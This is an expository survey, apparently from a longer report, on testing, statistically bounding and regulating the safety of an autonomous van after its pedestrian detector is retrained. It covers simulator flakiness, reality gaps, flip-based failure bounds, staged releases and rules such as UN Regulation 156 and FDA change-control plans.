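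Terrosi and colleagues present their numbers as proof that the effect exists and do not generalise them to real vehicles. Their car was very unsafe. Even C5 crashed about once every 3.4 kilometres in the lightest traffic without the guard. They trained the controller only once, so they could not estimate how often further training weakens a guard. Each drive ended at the first crash, so each controller had at most 600 crashes per traffic level. With so few crashes, the 4% difference in the lightest traffic could easily be due to chance, but the fall in coverage is too large for that. Because of the replay method, the guard could prevent crashes but could never cause them by braking hard.

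The effect ranged from 4% to 18%, depending on the traffic. Even for this simulated car, calculating the overall effect in service would require knowing how much of its driving takes place in each kind of traffic. The study still shows that a safety case cannot assume that making the controller safer also makes the vehicle safer.

### Testing a robot after replacing one module

Testing the whole system after every change takes a lot of effort. *Regression Test Selection for Updated Capability Modules in Compositional ML Systems* describes a way to reduce this testing and reports trials on simulated robot arms. In the main task, two arms fit a peg into a hole in four phases (reach, grasp, lift and place), each controlled by a separate learned module. The researchers trained four versions of each module that differed only in random seed. They then replaced one module at a time and measured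 how often the whole robot succeeded in 100 attempts.

The study's low-effort test, called a probe, lets one module control the robot for an entire attempt at the task and measures how often the robot succeeds. One reach module succeeded 88% of the time, while no other module of any kind exceeded 32%. Installing this module in robots that lacked it raised their success rates by 46 to 55 percentage points, and removing it from the robot that had it lowered success by 31 to 59 points. The average effect of all reach-module replacements was close to zero because gains and losses cancelled out.

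The researchers also blended the weights of the best reach module with those of weaker ones. Across 33 blends, the correlation between the robot's success rate and the module's probe score was 0.94. Measuring how differently a module moved from the other reach modules was a poor substitute for the probe score, since the best module ranked only third of four by that measure.

They then used the probes to decide whether to accept 48 replacements, 24 of which they counted as regressions. If the old and new modules' scores differed by at least 10 points, they relied on the probes, and otherwise they tested the whole robot. This rule led to the right decision in 39 of the 48 cases and required whole-robot tests in 24. Running the same number of tests on randomly chosen cases led to the right decision in about 36. A conventional tool that tracks changed files selected either every test or none,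 as expected when only the weights change.

The probe rule still accepted 9 of the 24 regressions. Testing the whole robot in all 48 cases led to 12 being accepted, because the acceptance rule tolerated drops of less than 5 points while the reference answer counted any drop as a regression. When the researchers used 30 attempts per test instead of 100, full testing looked much better than the probes alone, at 85% correct against 65%. The comparison therefore depends heavily on the number of attempts per test.

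In these experiments, a better module generally improved the whole robot, unlike in Terrosi's car, probably because the parts work together differently. The arm's modules act one after another, so a failure in an early phase can ruin the attempt. In the car, the guard matters only where the controller fails, so its value depends on which failures the controller still has. A second task, opening a door, also showed that a module's place in the sequence matters. A good grasp module raised one robot's success rate from 0% to 83%, but a good module for the last phase did not help the same robot because it never reached that phase.

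The probe has no direct equivalent for the van, because a detector cannot drive by itself. The researchers measured the savings on only one simulated task, and most of their modules performed poorly. A measure that misses 9 of 24 regressions would not justify skipping tests on a road vehicle, but a similar one might help the van's developers decide which tests to run first.

### When the testing software changes

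Comparing a system before and after an update also assumes that the tests stay the same. Tests run inside a harness, the software that feeds inputs to a system and scores its outputs. Huo, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *One Verdict Is Not Enough*, found that changing the harness can alter many results even if the model is unchanged.

The researchers tested two world models, networks that learn to predict how a scene will develop. Such models are now used in simulation, driving and robot planning. Each of the 506 tests paired a video of a possible event with one of an impossible event, such as a solid object passing through a barrier. The model passed if it scored the possible video as more plausible. They ran each test under four settings that varied how many frames the model used at a time.

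Whether a test passed or failed often depended on the setting. Across both models, at least three of the four settings produced the same result in 875 cases, but in 263 of these (30%) the remaining setting produced the opposite result. In another 126 cases, the test passed under two settings and failed under the other two.

The harness also had a fault that averaged meaningless zeros into the scores for V-JEPA 2, a video model from Meta. Correcting this raised accuracy only from 48.3% to 48.5%, but 11 tests changed category. Eight of those switched between passing under all four settings and failing under all four.

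A later, deliberate change to the scoring had a much larger effect. Accuracy rose from 48.5% (228 of 470 tests) to 51.1% (226 of 442), even though the model got two fewer tests right, because more tests ended in ties, which the accuracy figure leaves out. Of the 506 tests, 214 changed category, and 114 of those got worse. Counting only negative flips in the majority answer would have missed 43 of these regressions, because a test that used to pass under all four settings and now passes under three still counts as a pass.

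V-JEPA 2 was about as accurate as guessing when choosing between two videos, and its answers may change more easily than a good detector's. Huo and colleagues studied only two harness changes, both on this model. Even so, the van's developers face the same problem. If they update the detector and the simulator's playback software together and the van then brakes late, they cannot tell which update caused it. They can separate the causes by running the old detector with the new playback software.

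### Simulators that give different results on repeated runs

Huo's tests gave the same result whenever the researchers repeated a setting, but driving simulators often give different results when a test is repeated. Engineers call a test flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails when nothing has been changed.

In 2020, Bloomfield and colleagues could not exactly repeat simulator tests of a self-driving golf cart because the simulator's timing varied from test to test. They warned that developers who rerun a test on a changed system cannot assume that the change is the only difference between the two runs.

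CARLA can also behave differently on repeated runs with identical inputs, according to *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025). *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) reports that Osikowicz and colleagues found a third of the driving scenarios they ran in CARLA to be potentially flaky, for reasons that included bugs and the rendering engine. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) found that only 1% to 5% of tests were flaky, depending on the definition of failure. These figures come from different set-ups, so the van's developers would have to measure flakiness in their own simulator.

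Test results can vary between runs even when the simulator is perfectly repeatable. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) describes an industrial program that assigns lifts to passengers. Its simulator is deterministic, but the program uses a randomised search, so it may assign different lifts each time.

Flaky tests can look like regressions. Suppose 300 of the van's 1,000 simulated drives each have a 10% chance of failing with a hard stop, whichever detector is in use. If the developers run each drive once with each detector, about 300 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 27 drives will, by chance, pass with the old detector and fail with the new one. About 27 others will appear to improve for the same reason.

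Because the same simulated drive can turn out differently from run to run, developers usually repeat each drive and compare failure rates. If a drive fails in 2 of 20 runs with the old detector and 12 of 20 with the new one, something has probably changed, but chance could reasonably explain a rise from 2 to 4. Repeating only the drives whose results differed at first saves time but can miss regressions, since a drive that never failed before and now fails one time in five still has an 80% chance of passing its first run.

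### Differences between simulated and real driving

A simulator can give repeatable results that still differ from what happens on the road. In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) explain that a simulator can give testers false confidence by hiding failures that occur in reality, or raise false alarms by producing failures that do not. They reviewed 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality, and only 61 reported more than one kind of measure, such as sensor accuracy together with driving behaviour. They caution that making a simulation more realistic in one respect does not show that its tests will have the same outcomes as they would on the road.

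Both errors appeared in an experiment on a small indoor car with a camera and a laser depth sensor. For *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) built a simulated copy of the car and its tracks. They tested an end-to-end network and a modular driving system with separate perception and planning. They also tried two methods between full simulation and real driving. One combined the real car with fully simulated sensor data, and the other, mixed reality, inserted virtual objects into the real sensor data.

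| Failed runs | Real car and sensors | Full simulation | Real car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular system, difficult course | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| End-to-end system, difficult course | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end system, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not tested | 3 of 3 |

When the researchers gave the modular system the true positions of the obstacles, the real car completed all eight runs. Its failures had therefore come from perception, and the simulated sensor had been too clean to reveal them. Mixed-reality testing produced the same number of failures as real-world testing every time. The tests used a small car and few runs, and on an easier course both systems succeeded under every test method.

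Engineers who took part in *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies, said that the lighting, shadows and sensor behaviour that perception depends on are costly or difficult to reproduce in simulation. A simulation good enough for testing a planner may be unsuitable for testing perception, which is the part of the van that the developers changed.

Some simulator errors cancel when developers compare two versions. If the simulated brakes are 10% too strong for both detectors, developers may still be able to tell which detector is worse. *Fail2Drive* (2026), a set of simulated driving tests, similarly pairs each unfamiliar route with a familiar one at the same place and with the same traffic, which isolates the effect of the unfamiliar feature. *Fail2Drive* does not claim that its results transfer directly to real roads. Errors in simulated images are less likely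 to cancel for the van, because its new detector may respond to simulated cones differently from the old one for reasons that do not matter on a real street.

### Choosing cases for the track

Running tests in more than one simulator can reveal some of these errors. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) proposes prioritizing test cases that have the same outcome in different simulators, on the grounds that these results are less likely to be flaky. Agreement is weaker evidence of how the vehicle will behave on the road, because simulators can share a fault. If neither simulator reproduces glare from a wet street, both may wrongly show the van braking in time.

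Physical tests can reveal problems that simulations miss. Bloomfield and colleagues put their golf cart on rollers in a laboratory and placed a panel with a printed car in front of it. The detector often labelled the panel a "bed". The laser scanner, which was part of the cart's guard, sometimes failed to detect an obstacle in the camera's blind spot. Neither problem had appeared in the fully virtual tests. But laboratory tests can also produce artificial failures, and the researchers suspected that the blank space around the printed car had confused the detector.

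The van's developers cannot repeat 1,000 simulated drives on a track, so they have to choose which ones to run. They should include drives that the new detector failed in simulation and some that both detectors passed, especially drives at dusk or in rain, where the result depends on the sensors. Repeating only the failures could show where the simulation wrongly predicted failure, but not where it wrongly predicted success. The small car's modular system, for example, passed every simulated run on the difficult course, but the real car failed half its runs there. A team that took only simulated failures to the track would have skipped that course. Mixed reality would let the van's developers test a real van with a virtual child in its path.

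Track tests are harder to control and repeat than simulations, but they could confirm that the van loses track of a child in an orange coat at dusk. They would not show how often the fleet will meet such a child, because the testers stage every encounter.

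## Statistical evidence: how much testing a change needs

The van's developers can stage a meeting with a child in an orange coat, but they also need to know how often the van would fail in ordinary service. Dangerous failures are rare, so a week of driving will usually contain none. A long enough run of successes still gives an upper limit on the failure rate.

### The number of tests without a failure

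Let p be the probability that the van fails to slow or stop in time when it meets a pedestrian. It handles one encounter safely with probability 1 − p, and n separate encounters with probability (1 − p)^n. Suppose the operator wants p to be below 0.001. The developers then need a test that a van with p = 0.001 would have at most a 5% chance of passing:

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

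To claim with 95% confidence that the van's failure rate is below p = 0.001, the developers need 2,995 encounters without a failure. A target of one in a million takes about three million encounters. A single failure during the test raises the requirement for p = 0.001 from 2,995 encounters to about 4,740.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) point out in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that "confidence" has two different meanings. In the classical sense used here, it describes how hard the test is for an unsafe system to pass, not the probability that the system is safe. Suppose a firm tests 1,000 detectors that fail once in 1,000 encounters and ten that never fail. About 50 of the unsafe detectors will pass along with the ten safe ones, so most of the detectors that pass are unsafe.

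The formula assumes that the tests are independent. If 2,995 camera frames all show the same child crossing the road, they amount to little more than one test. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) is part of the work on cautious calculations for cases where independence is doubtful. The tests must also match real use. A limit based on a sample with hardly any encounters at dusk does not apply to a fleet that often drives then. The oracle must be right as well. If reviewers overlook half of all failures, a van that fails once in 500 encounters appears to fail once in 1,000, and 2,995 apparent successes support a limit no lower than 0.002.

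The 5% does not include the chance that one of these assumptions is false. Bloomfield and colleagues treat that chance as a separate doubt, record it as a defeater, and use it to lower the confidence in the claim. They say that how to combine the two kinds of doubt is a research topic, and they expect engineers to rely on qualitative judgement in many cases.

### Road miles and software updates

Kalra and Paddock's 2016 RAND Corporation report, *Driving to Safety*, applied the same formula to whole vehicles, treating each mile as a test. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Showing with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse would take 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Injuries are more common, so showing the same for injuries would take 3.9 million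 miles without one, or about two months for the same fleet. Showing that the death rate is 20% better than that of human drivers would take the fleet about 11 billion miles and 500 years.

Fleets have since grown. At the same pace, the 3,871 robotaxis that Waymo recalled in June 2026 would cover 275 million miles in about four months. But those cars were already on the road, so their miles could not have served as proof before release. *CUBICS* (2026), which proposes a method for estimating the performance of learned components, still calls it impractical to demonstrate the rate of rare catastrophes by mileage alone.

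The formula also assumes that the vehicle stays the same during the test. If an operator changes the software every two months, a fleet that needs four months to cover 275 million miles never completes the test on any version. Kalra and Paddock say that, as vehicles improve, it will take many millions of miles to verify changes in their performance, but they do not propose a way to apply evidence from one version to the next.

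### How much of the old record still counts

The simplest response to an update is to repeat all the testing. This avoids any assumption about how the two versions are related, but it discards the evidence from the old version and delays repairs. If a new detector has to repeat a year of tests, vehicles using the old one will keep driving into closed lanes during that year.

Keeping all the old evidence requires no extra testing, but it assumes that the new detector fails no more often than the old one, which is what the developers are trying to find out. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) write in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* that existing practice often either keeps all the old evidence or discards all of it, and they consider both options unsatisfactory.

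To carry over part of the evidence, the developers need a link between the two failure rates, and negative flips provide one. Whenever the new detector causes a failure, the old one would either have failed too or have succeeded. The first kind of case cannot be more common than the old detector's failures, and the second kind is a negative flip. Therefore:

new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + negative flip rate

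Both rates must refer to the same event. If a failure means that the van does not stop in time, a flip counts only if it would have kept the van from stopping in time. The bound is conservative because it does not subtract the failures that the new detector corrects.

The developers know neither rate exactly, so they have to put a limit on each and divide the permitted 5% doubt between them. Suppose they allow 2.5% for each. The chance that at least one limit is wrong is then at most 5%, even if the two errors are related. For a target of 0.001, they might try to show that the old rate is below 0.0001 and the flip rate below 0.0009. With 2.5% doubt, the 3 in the formula becomes 3.69:

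old record: 3.69 / 0.0001 ≈ 36,900 encounters without a failure

comparison: 3.69 / 0.0009 ≈ 4,100 encounters without a dangerous flip

| Target failure rate | Tests if starting from zero | Old detector's failure-free record | Comparisons without a dangerous flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 36,900 | 4,100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 3.7 million | 410,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 37 million | 4.1 million |

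Even with a long old record, the comparison needs more new cases than starting from zero, however the 5% doubt is divided between the two. If the record is so long that it uses almost none of the 5%, the developers still need about 3,330 comparisons for the first target, because the limit on flips has to be stricter than the target.

The advantage is that each case is easier to collect. The old detector can keep driving all 200 vans while the new one processes the same pictures in the background, so the public is not exposed to the new one's mistakes. At 80,000 encounters a day, the fleet supplies 4.1 million comparisons in 51 days. People need to examine only the disagreements, but they still have to judge or simulate what the van would have done next, because the recorded pictures don't show what would have happened if the van had braked later.

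Developers need 4,100 comparisons for a target of 0.001, whether they adjusted one weight or retrained the whole network. They can reduce this number only if they can show that the change has no effect in certain situations. For example, a change to the planner's stopping distance for cones can cause flips only in pedestrian encounters that also involve a cone. If 12% of pedestrian encounters in real traffic do, about 490 comparisons with cones are enough. Impact analysis can therefore save a lot of testing after a change to written code, but not after retraining the detector.

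The method also fails if dangerous flips are too common. Retrained image classifiers have shown flip rates of several percent. Most flips in a van would be harmless, but if one encounter in 1,000 contained a dangerous flip, no number of comparisons could show that the new detector met the target of 0.001. The developers would have to test the new detector directly, since it might still have corrected more failures than it introduced.

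### Combining tests with prior beliefs

Developers usually have reasons to expect a system to be safe before they test it on the road. Bayesian inference lets them combine those reasons with test results. An assessor starts with a prior distribution, which assigns probabilities to the possible failure rates. Each successful test then makes the higher rates less probable. In this approach, "95% confidence" means a 95% probability that the failure rate is below the limit, given the prior and the tests.

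Choosing the prior is difficult. Zhao and colleagues warn that when testing produces few or no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on details of the prior that nobody can justify. An assessor may have grounds to say "I am 80% sure that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000" but no grounds for choosing the exact shape of a probability distribution over all possible rates.

In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the part of the prior belief that they can defend. The method then uses whichever prior distribution consistent with that belief gives the least favourable conclusion. In the worst case for the 80% belief and a target of 1 in 1,000, 80 of 100 imaginary vans have a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in each encounter, and the other 20 have a chance just over 1 in 1,000. After 1,731 encounters each, about 67.3 of the first group and 3.5 of the second will have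 had no failure. A van with no failures therefore has a 67.3/70.8, or 95%, probability of belonging to the first group.

The prior belief reduces the number of encounters needed from 2,995 to 1,731, although the two kinds of confidence are not strictly comparable. If the assessor were only 50% sure at the start, the number would be about 3,270. So a prior belief reduces testing only when it is fairly strong, and someone has to support it with evidence such as verification results or a record of similar systems.

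### Replacing a system with one thought to be better

The developers of a retrained detector know a lot about the old one and believe that the new one is better. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) examines how much such a belief should count as evidence. One of its examples is a nuclear plant that replaces its protection system.

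They calculated the highest expected failure rate of the new system. The expected rate is the average of all the rates the system might have, weighted by their probabilities. This table shows some of their results for an assessor who is 90% confident that the new system is no worse than the old one.

| Further belief about the old system | After 1,000 failure-free runs of the new system | After 10,000 |
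|---|---|---|
| 99% sure that it fails at most once in 1,000 runs | 0.00104 | 0.001 |
| The same, and 50% sure that it never fails | 0.00036 | 0.000037 |
| The same, and 95% sure that it never fails | 0.000061 | 0.0000061 |
| A complete probability distribution averaging about 0.001 | 0.00067 | 0.00026 |

With only the first belief, the figure can never fall below 0.001, however many tests the new system passes. This holds even if the new system is certain to be no worse than the old one, because both could still fail exactly once in 1,000 runs. It helps to have reason to think that the old system may be far better than the limit, and the possibility that it never fails helps most.

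This is a problem for the van, because its detector certainly makes mistakes. Zhao and colleagues suggest that confidence could come instead from the safety monitors around a learned component, since these can be simple written code that engineers can verify by conventional methods. But they note that changing the learned component changes which failures a monitor has to catch, as it did in the simulations by Terrosi and colleagues.

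Putting a number on the belief that a change is an improvement is hard too. Littlewood and colleagues knew of no case where anyone had done so, and they chose their own examples arbitrarily. They think strong confidence is reasonable when engineers add extra safety checks to an otherwise unchanged system. They are more cautious about replacing a component, because a component that is more reliable by its own specification can make the system less reliable. Retraining the detector for roadworks is closer to replacing a component than to adding safety checks.

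They also warn that using the old system's failure-rate distribution as the prior for the new one is optimistic, although it looks cautious when the assessor is certain that the new system is better. Suppose the old detector is equally likely to have a failure rate of zero or 0.01. If the assessor assumes the same for the new detector, and it passes 1,000 tests, its expected failure rate drops to 0.0000004, because a detector with a failure rate of 0.01 would almost never pass them all. But if the old detector's rate is 0.01, the new one's might be 0.001. A detector with that lower rate has a 37% chance of passing all the tests, so the expected rate after they are passed is 0.00027, more than 600 times as high.

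Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues calculate how much old evidence can add when conditions change, using the example of a vehicle that moves from winter to summer driving in the same city. The assessor is 80% sure that the failure rate is at most 0.0001 in each season and 90% sure that the summer rate is no higher than the winter rate. The vehicle has completed 200 summer scenarios without a failure. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises the worst-case confidence that the summer rate is below 0.001 from 84.4% to 89.9%. These winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones, but further winter driving adds less and less confidence.

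The software in that example stays the same, and the paper leaves software changes to future work. The exchange rate might well be worse for a retrained detector. Weather and traffic statistics can support the belief that summer is no worse, and in the example they show difficult scenarios falling from 14% of driving to 9%. The developers have no comparable statistics on how retraining affects the detection of children at dusk.

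### What a limited release can reveal

Even with all these methods, developers may not reach the confidence they want. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) describes a circular problem in which only large-scale deployment can settle the remaining uncertainty, but that uncertainty is a reason not to deploy. It proposes combining validation and sound engineering with feedback after release and a strong safety culture.

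A limited release breaks the circle by exposing few people at first. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) describe the statistical basis that Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini gave this practice in 2022. Their method, called "confidence bootstrapping" by Bishop and colleagues, uses past safe operation to calculate a lower limit on the probability of no failure over a finite future period. The predictions improve as safe operation continues. According to *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025), Bishop and colleagues consider the practice inevitable because claims about such low accident rates have a non-negligible chance of being wrong.

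A simplified version of the calculation shows why it works. Suppose the developers are 90% confident that retraining has introduced no dangerous regression, and have no idea how often a regression would cause a failure if there is one. Of 100 such updates, 90 never cause a new failure. In the least favourable case, each of the other ten causes a failure about once in 1,400 encounters. About 4.9 of those ten get through the first 1,000 encounters without a failure, and 2.4 get through the next 1,000 as well. After 1,000 clean encounters, the probability of another 1,000 is therefore at least

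(90 + 2.4) / (90 + 4.9) = 97.4%

This guarantee holds whatever the regression's true frequency, because a common regression would probably have appeared already and a rare one will probably not appear in the next 1,000 encounters. If the operator instead plans 10,000 further encounters, the guarantee falls to 92.7%, so it is safer to extend a release in steps, each about as long as the record so far.

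A 2.6% chance of a failure is still large if the failure could kill someone. Before the first encounter, the guarantee is only 90%, so the earliest stage depends most on other protection, such as low speeds or a safety driver. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) also describes restrictions that operators relax as confidence grows.

Suppose the operator puts the new detector into five of its 200 vans for 30 days. If each van encounters 400 pedestrians a day, the five vans will have 60,000 encounters in total.

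| Failure rate per encounter | Chance that five vans have at least one failure in 30 days | Expected failures per year with all 200 vans |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Almost 100% | 29,200 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 45% | 292 |
| 1 in 1 million | 6% | 29 |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.06% | 0.3 |

A common failure would show up quickly in the small fleet of five vans. If the failure rate is 1 in 1,000 encounters, there is an 86% chance of a failure on the first day. Using a small fleet also limits the harm from rarer failures. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, the five vans would average fewer than one failure a month, while the full fleet would have about 24. But a month without a failure supports only an upper limit of 1 in 20,000 on the failure rate, and at that rate the full fleet would have four failures a day. The five vans would have to drive for about four years to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure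 that happens once in a million encounters.

The operator can detect some changes sooner by counting more frequent events, such as hard stops or human takeovers. With five vans, it can easily tell within a month that hard stops have doubled. Zhao and colleagues argue, however, that developers should not base safety decisions on an extrapolated trend in human takeovers, though such a trend is useful for planning.

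Restricting a release limits the evidence it can provide. If the five vans drive only in daylight on slow streets, their 60,000 encounters provide no direct evidence about driving at dusk. When the operator allows evening driving, it has to start a new record for those conditions.

The evidence also depends on what the logs record. Salako and Muhammad studied records that show when a safety monitor was wrong but not whether it raised a false alarm or missed a danger. They found that even an assessor who tries to use such records cautiously can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. If the guard brakes and nothing happens, the logs don't record what the van would have hit without it. The operator has to reconstruct that, and the answer depends on the model used.

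### Targeted tests

Testers who suspect a particular weakness can find it much faster by staging the situation than by ordinary driving. Suppose one pedestrian encounter in 100,000 involves a child in an orange coat at dusk, and the new detector causes a failure in a fifth of those encounters, for an overall failure rate of two in a million. Ordinary driving would take about 1.5 million encounters to have a 95% chance of revealing the problem. A tester who stages the situation needs only 14 attempts for the same chance, because the probability that all 14 pass is 0.8^14, or about 0.044.

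These 14 tests do not show how dangerous the van is in service. To calculate an overall rate, the developers have to multiply the failure rate in each situation by how often the situation occurs, and then add the results:

overall rate = Σ (frequency of situation × failure rate in that situation)

*CUBICS* uses a model of this kind, with a separate failure probability for each situation. If children in orange coats turn out to be ten times as common as the developers thought, they contribute ten times as much to the failure rate. The sum also omits any situation nobody listed.

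Importance sampling lets developers target rare situations in simulation and still estimate the overall failure rate. They make a rare situation more common in the simulator and count each failure for correspondingly less. For example, they might make the child in orange 1,000 times as common, so that she appears in 100 of 10,000 simulated encounters. If the van fails in 20 of these, each failure counts as 1/1,000, which gives 0.02 failures per 10,000 encounters, or two in a million again. Researchers have used such methods to test entire driving systems, but Salako and Muhammad note that these methods typically need a validated simulation model or similarly detailed information. If the simulated child is easier to detect than a real one, the estimated rate will be wrong, even if it is precise.

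## Rules for releasing a changed system

After the van's developers test the new detector, somebody has to approve its release. Under most current rules, the developer first decides whether the change is significant enough to need review by someone outside the company.

### Standards and guidance for engineers

ISO 26262, a safety standard for road vehicles, requires an impact analysis of every requested change. Under the 2018 edition, engineers identify the type of change, the documents and parts it affects, and its possible effect on safety. People authorised by the company, typically including the project manager and the safety manager, then accept, reject or postpone the change. The company repeats the verification that the analysis identifies as necessary, so an effect that engineers overlook in the analysis may also go untested. A separate document, ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), covers artificial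 intelligence in road vehicles.

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, centres on the safety case. The developer has to keep the case valid as the product or its surroundings change, and an independent assessor examines it. UL 4600 sets no pass/fail criteria for road safety, so the developer and the assessor must decide how much testing is enough.

British guidance gives less help with changes after release. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) sets out a University of York method for building a safety case. Version 1.1, issued on 27 July 2026, mainly revises the verification stage. The method's top claim is that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life, but the method covers only activities before deployment. The van's developers could treat the retrained van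 as a new development, but they would still have to decide which of the method's 31 activities to repeat. For learned components, SACE refers engineers to AMLAS, a separate guide to assuring machine learning.

The Safety of Autonomous Systems Working Group (SASWG), part of a professional network called the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), publishes a list of objectives for developers to meet. The latest version, *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems V4* (2024), concentrates on systems that use machine learning. Its use of words such as "appropriate" and "suitable" is deliberate, and developers have to justify how they interpret them.

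*Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* (SASWG, 2020) moved adaptation from the level of single computations to that of the architecture, which concerns how computations fit into a larger system and how that system tolerates faults. This suits the van, whose guard may become less effective when the detector changes. However, the objectives give no numerical limit for accepting a retrained detector. SASWG (2022) also cautioned that the objectives were not yet "proven through use", although several projects had applied them.

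### Vehicle law

Before they can sell a model, vehicle makers in many countries need type approval, an official confirmation that it meets the regulations. *UN Regulation No 156* (2021), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe, extends this system to software updates. Authorities audit the manufacturer's process for managing updates, and the manufacturer then assesses each update itself. According to the software company itemis, the manufacturer has to determine whether the update affects the existing approval or requires an extension. One criterion is whether the earlier results still cover the updated vehicle. If they don't, the approval authority gets involved and can ask for more tests.

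This test is easier to apply to a lower speed limit than to a retrained detector. Suppose the van was approved partly because it braked for a dummy pedestrian in daylight. The new detector also recognises the dummy, so the manufacturer could argue that the old result still holds, and would not have to mention children at dusk if the approval tests never included them. The regulation also requires identification numbers for approved software. An inspector can use these to establish which detector a van is running, but not how that detector behaves.

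Regulators are still revising these rules. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for amendments to UN Regulations* (2026) describes proposed changes to 13 regulations, including Regulation 156. Manufacturers would have to tell testing bodies which hardware and software influence performance, and the testing bodies would avoid duplicate tests where possible. To decide which tests of a retrained detector are duplicates, they would again need to know what changed.

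The UN vehicle forum also approved rules for complete driving systems on 24 June 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes them as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. According to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, manufacturers will have to provide evidence that their system "poses no unreasonable risk", maintain audited safety processes throughout its life and monitor its performance continuously. A GlobalAutoRegs session report explains that the drafts rely more on safety management, a safety case and monitoring in service than on strict tests with pass marks.

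That approach suits systems whose makers cannot list every situation in advance, but it makes the outcome depend more on the manufacturer's argument. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary from a security company, describes the rules as setting performance goals rather than prescribing technologies, so a learned detector and a hand-written one would have to meet the same goals. The summary also describes the rules as consistent with Regulation 156, so the manufacturer's assessment of each update will probably remain the first step.

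The new rules are not yet in force. A treaty notice from the United Nations (2026) gives countries six months from 28 July 2026 to object, so the regulation cannot take effect before late January 2027. Countries in one of the two agreements involved will then accept each other's approvals, so a mistaken decision about an update could affect vehicles in many countries at once. The United States, Canada and China voted to add the same rules to the other agreement, which does not provide for mutual acceptance. The European Commission has suggested further amendments, including an emergency recovery plan for failures across a whole fleet. GlobalAutoRegs dates these amendments to 2 October 2026.

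The European Union has type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles, which *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended in March 2026. The rules cover the manufacturer's safety management, the assessment of its validation results and the data it must report from vehicles in use.

The EU's AI Act uses a different threshold, called a substantial modification. This is a change after release that was not foreseen or planned in the original assessment, and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems or alters the system's intended purpose. A substantial modification triggers a new conformity assessment, which checks whether the system meets those requirements. The EU has postponed these requirements, so they do not apply yet. The Act leaves most regulation of road vehicles to type-approval law, so this threshold would not apply directly to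 the van.

| Rule or guidance | Who first decides that a change is significant | What the developer must retest | Treatment of learned components |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | People the developer has authorised | Whatever the impact analysis identifies | No separate procedure |
| UL 4600 | The developer, subject to independent assessment | Whatever the safety case needs to stay valid | Its own section |
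| UN Regulation 156 | The manufacturer | Whatever the earlier approval results no longer cover | No separate procedure |
| EU AI Act | The provider of the system | Compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems | An exemption for planned changes to systems that keep learning |
| SACE 1.1 | Outside its scope after deployment | Outside its scope after deployment | AMLAS |
| SCSC objectives | The developer, who must justify its interpretation | Whatever the developer can justify as sufficient | The main focus |

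Regulators approve some changes directly. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* records that California's Department of Motor Vehicles approved an expansion of the company's operating domain on 21 November 2025. A company can describe such a change on a form by naming the new roads or weather conditions. It can also state that it has retrained a detector, but the regulator would not learn from the form which pedestrians the vehicle might now miss.

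### Approving a range of changes in advance

Alternatively, the developer and the regulator can agree in advance on a range of permitted changes and on the tests and acceptance limits that each change must meet. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this for medical devices. Normally, a device maker that changes its software must judge whether the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness and, if so, ask the FDA to review it. In 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The maker can then release changes that follow the plan without another application.

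The FDA's guidance of December 2024 on software that uses artificial intelligence divides a plan into three parts. An equivalent plan for the van might look like this:

| Part of the plan | What the FDA expects | Example for the van |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | A limited number of specific changes that the maker can test | Retrain the detector on more pictures from the same cameras, with the same labels and operating domain |
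| Modification protocol | Methods for handling data, retraining, evaluating performance and issuing updates | Use separate test pictures, miss at most 7% of pedestrians at dusk, simulate the whole van with its guard, then release to five vans |
| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of each change, alone and combined with others, and how the protocol controls them | Explain how the tests would reveal lost pedestrians, late braking and needless stops |

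Under the plan, the developers agree beforehand on what must not get worse and how they will check it. Nobody has to predict which answers will change. These rules would prevent the developers from releasing the retrained detector that missed 26% of pedestrians at dusk, even though its average accuracy improved.

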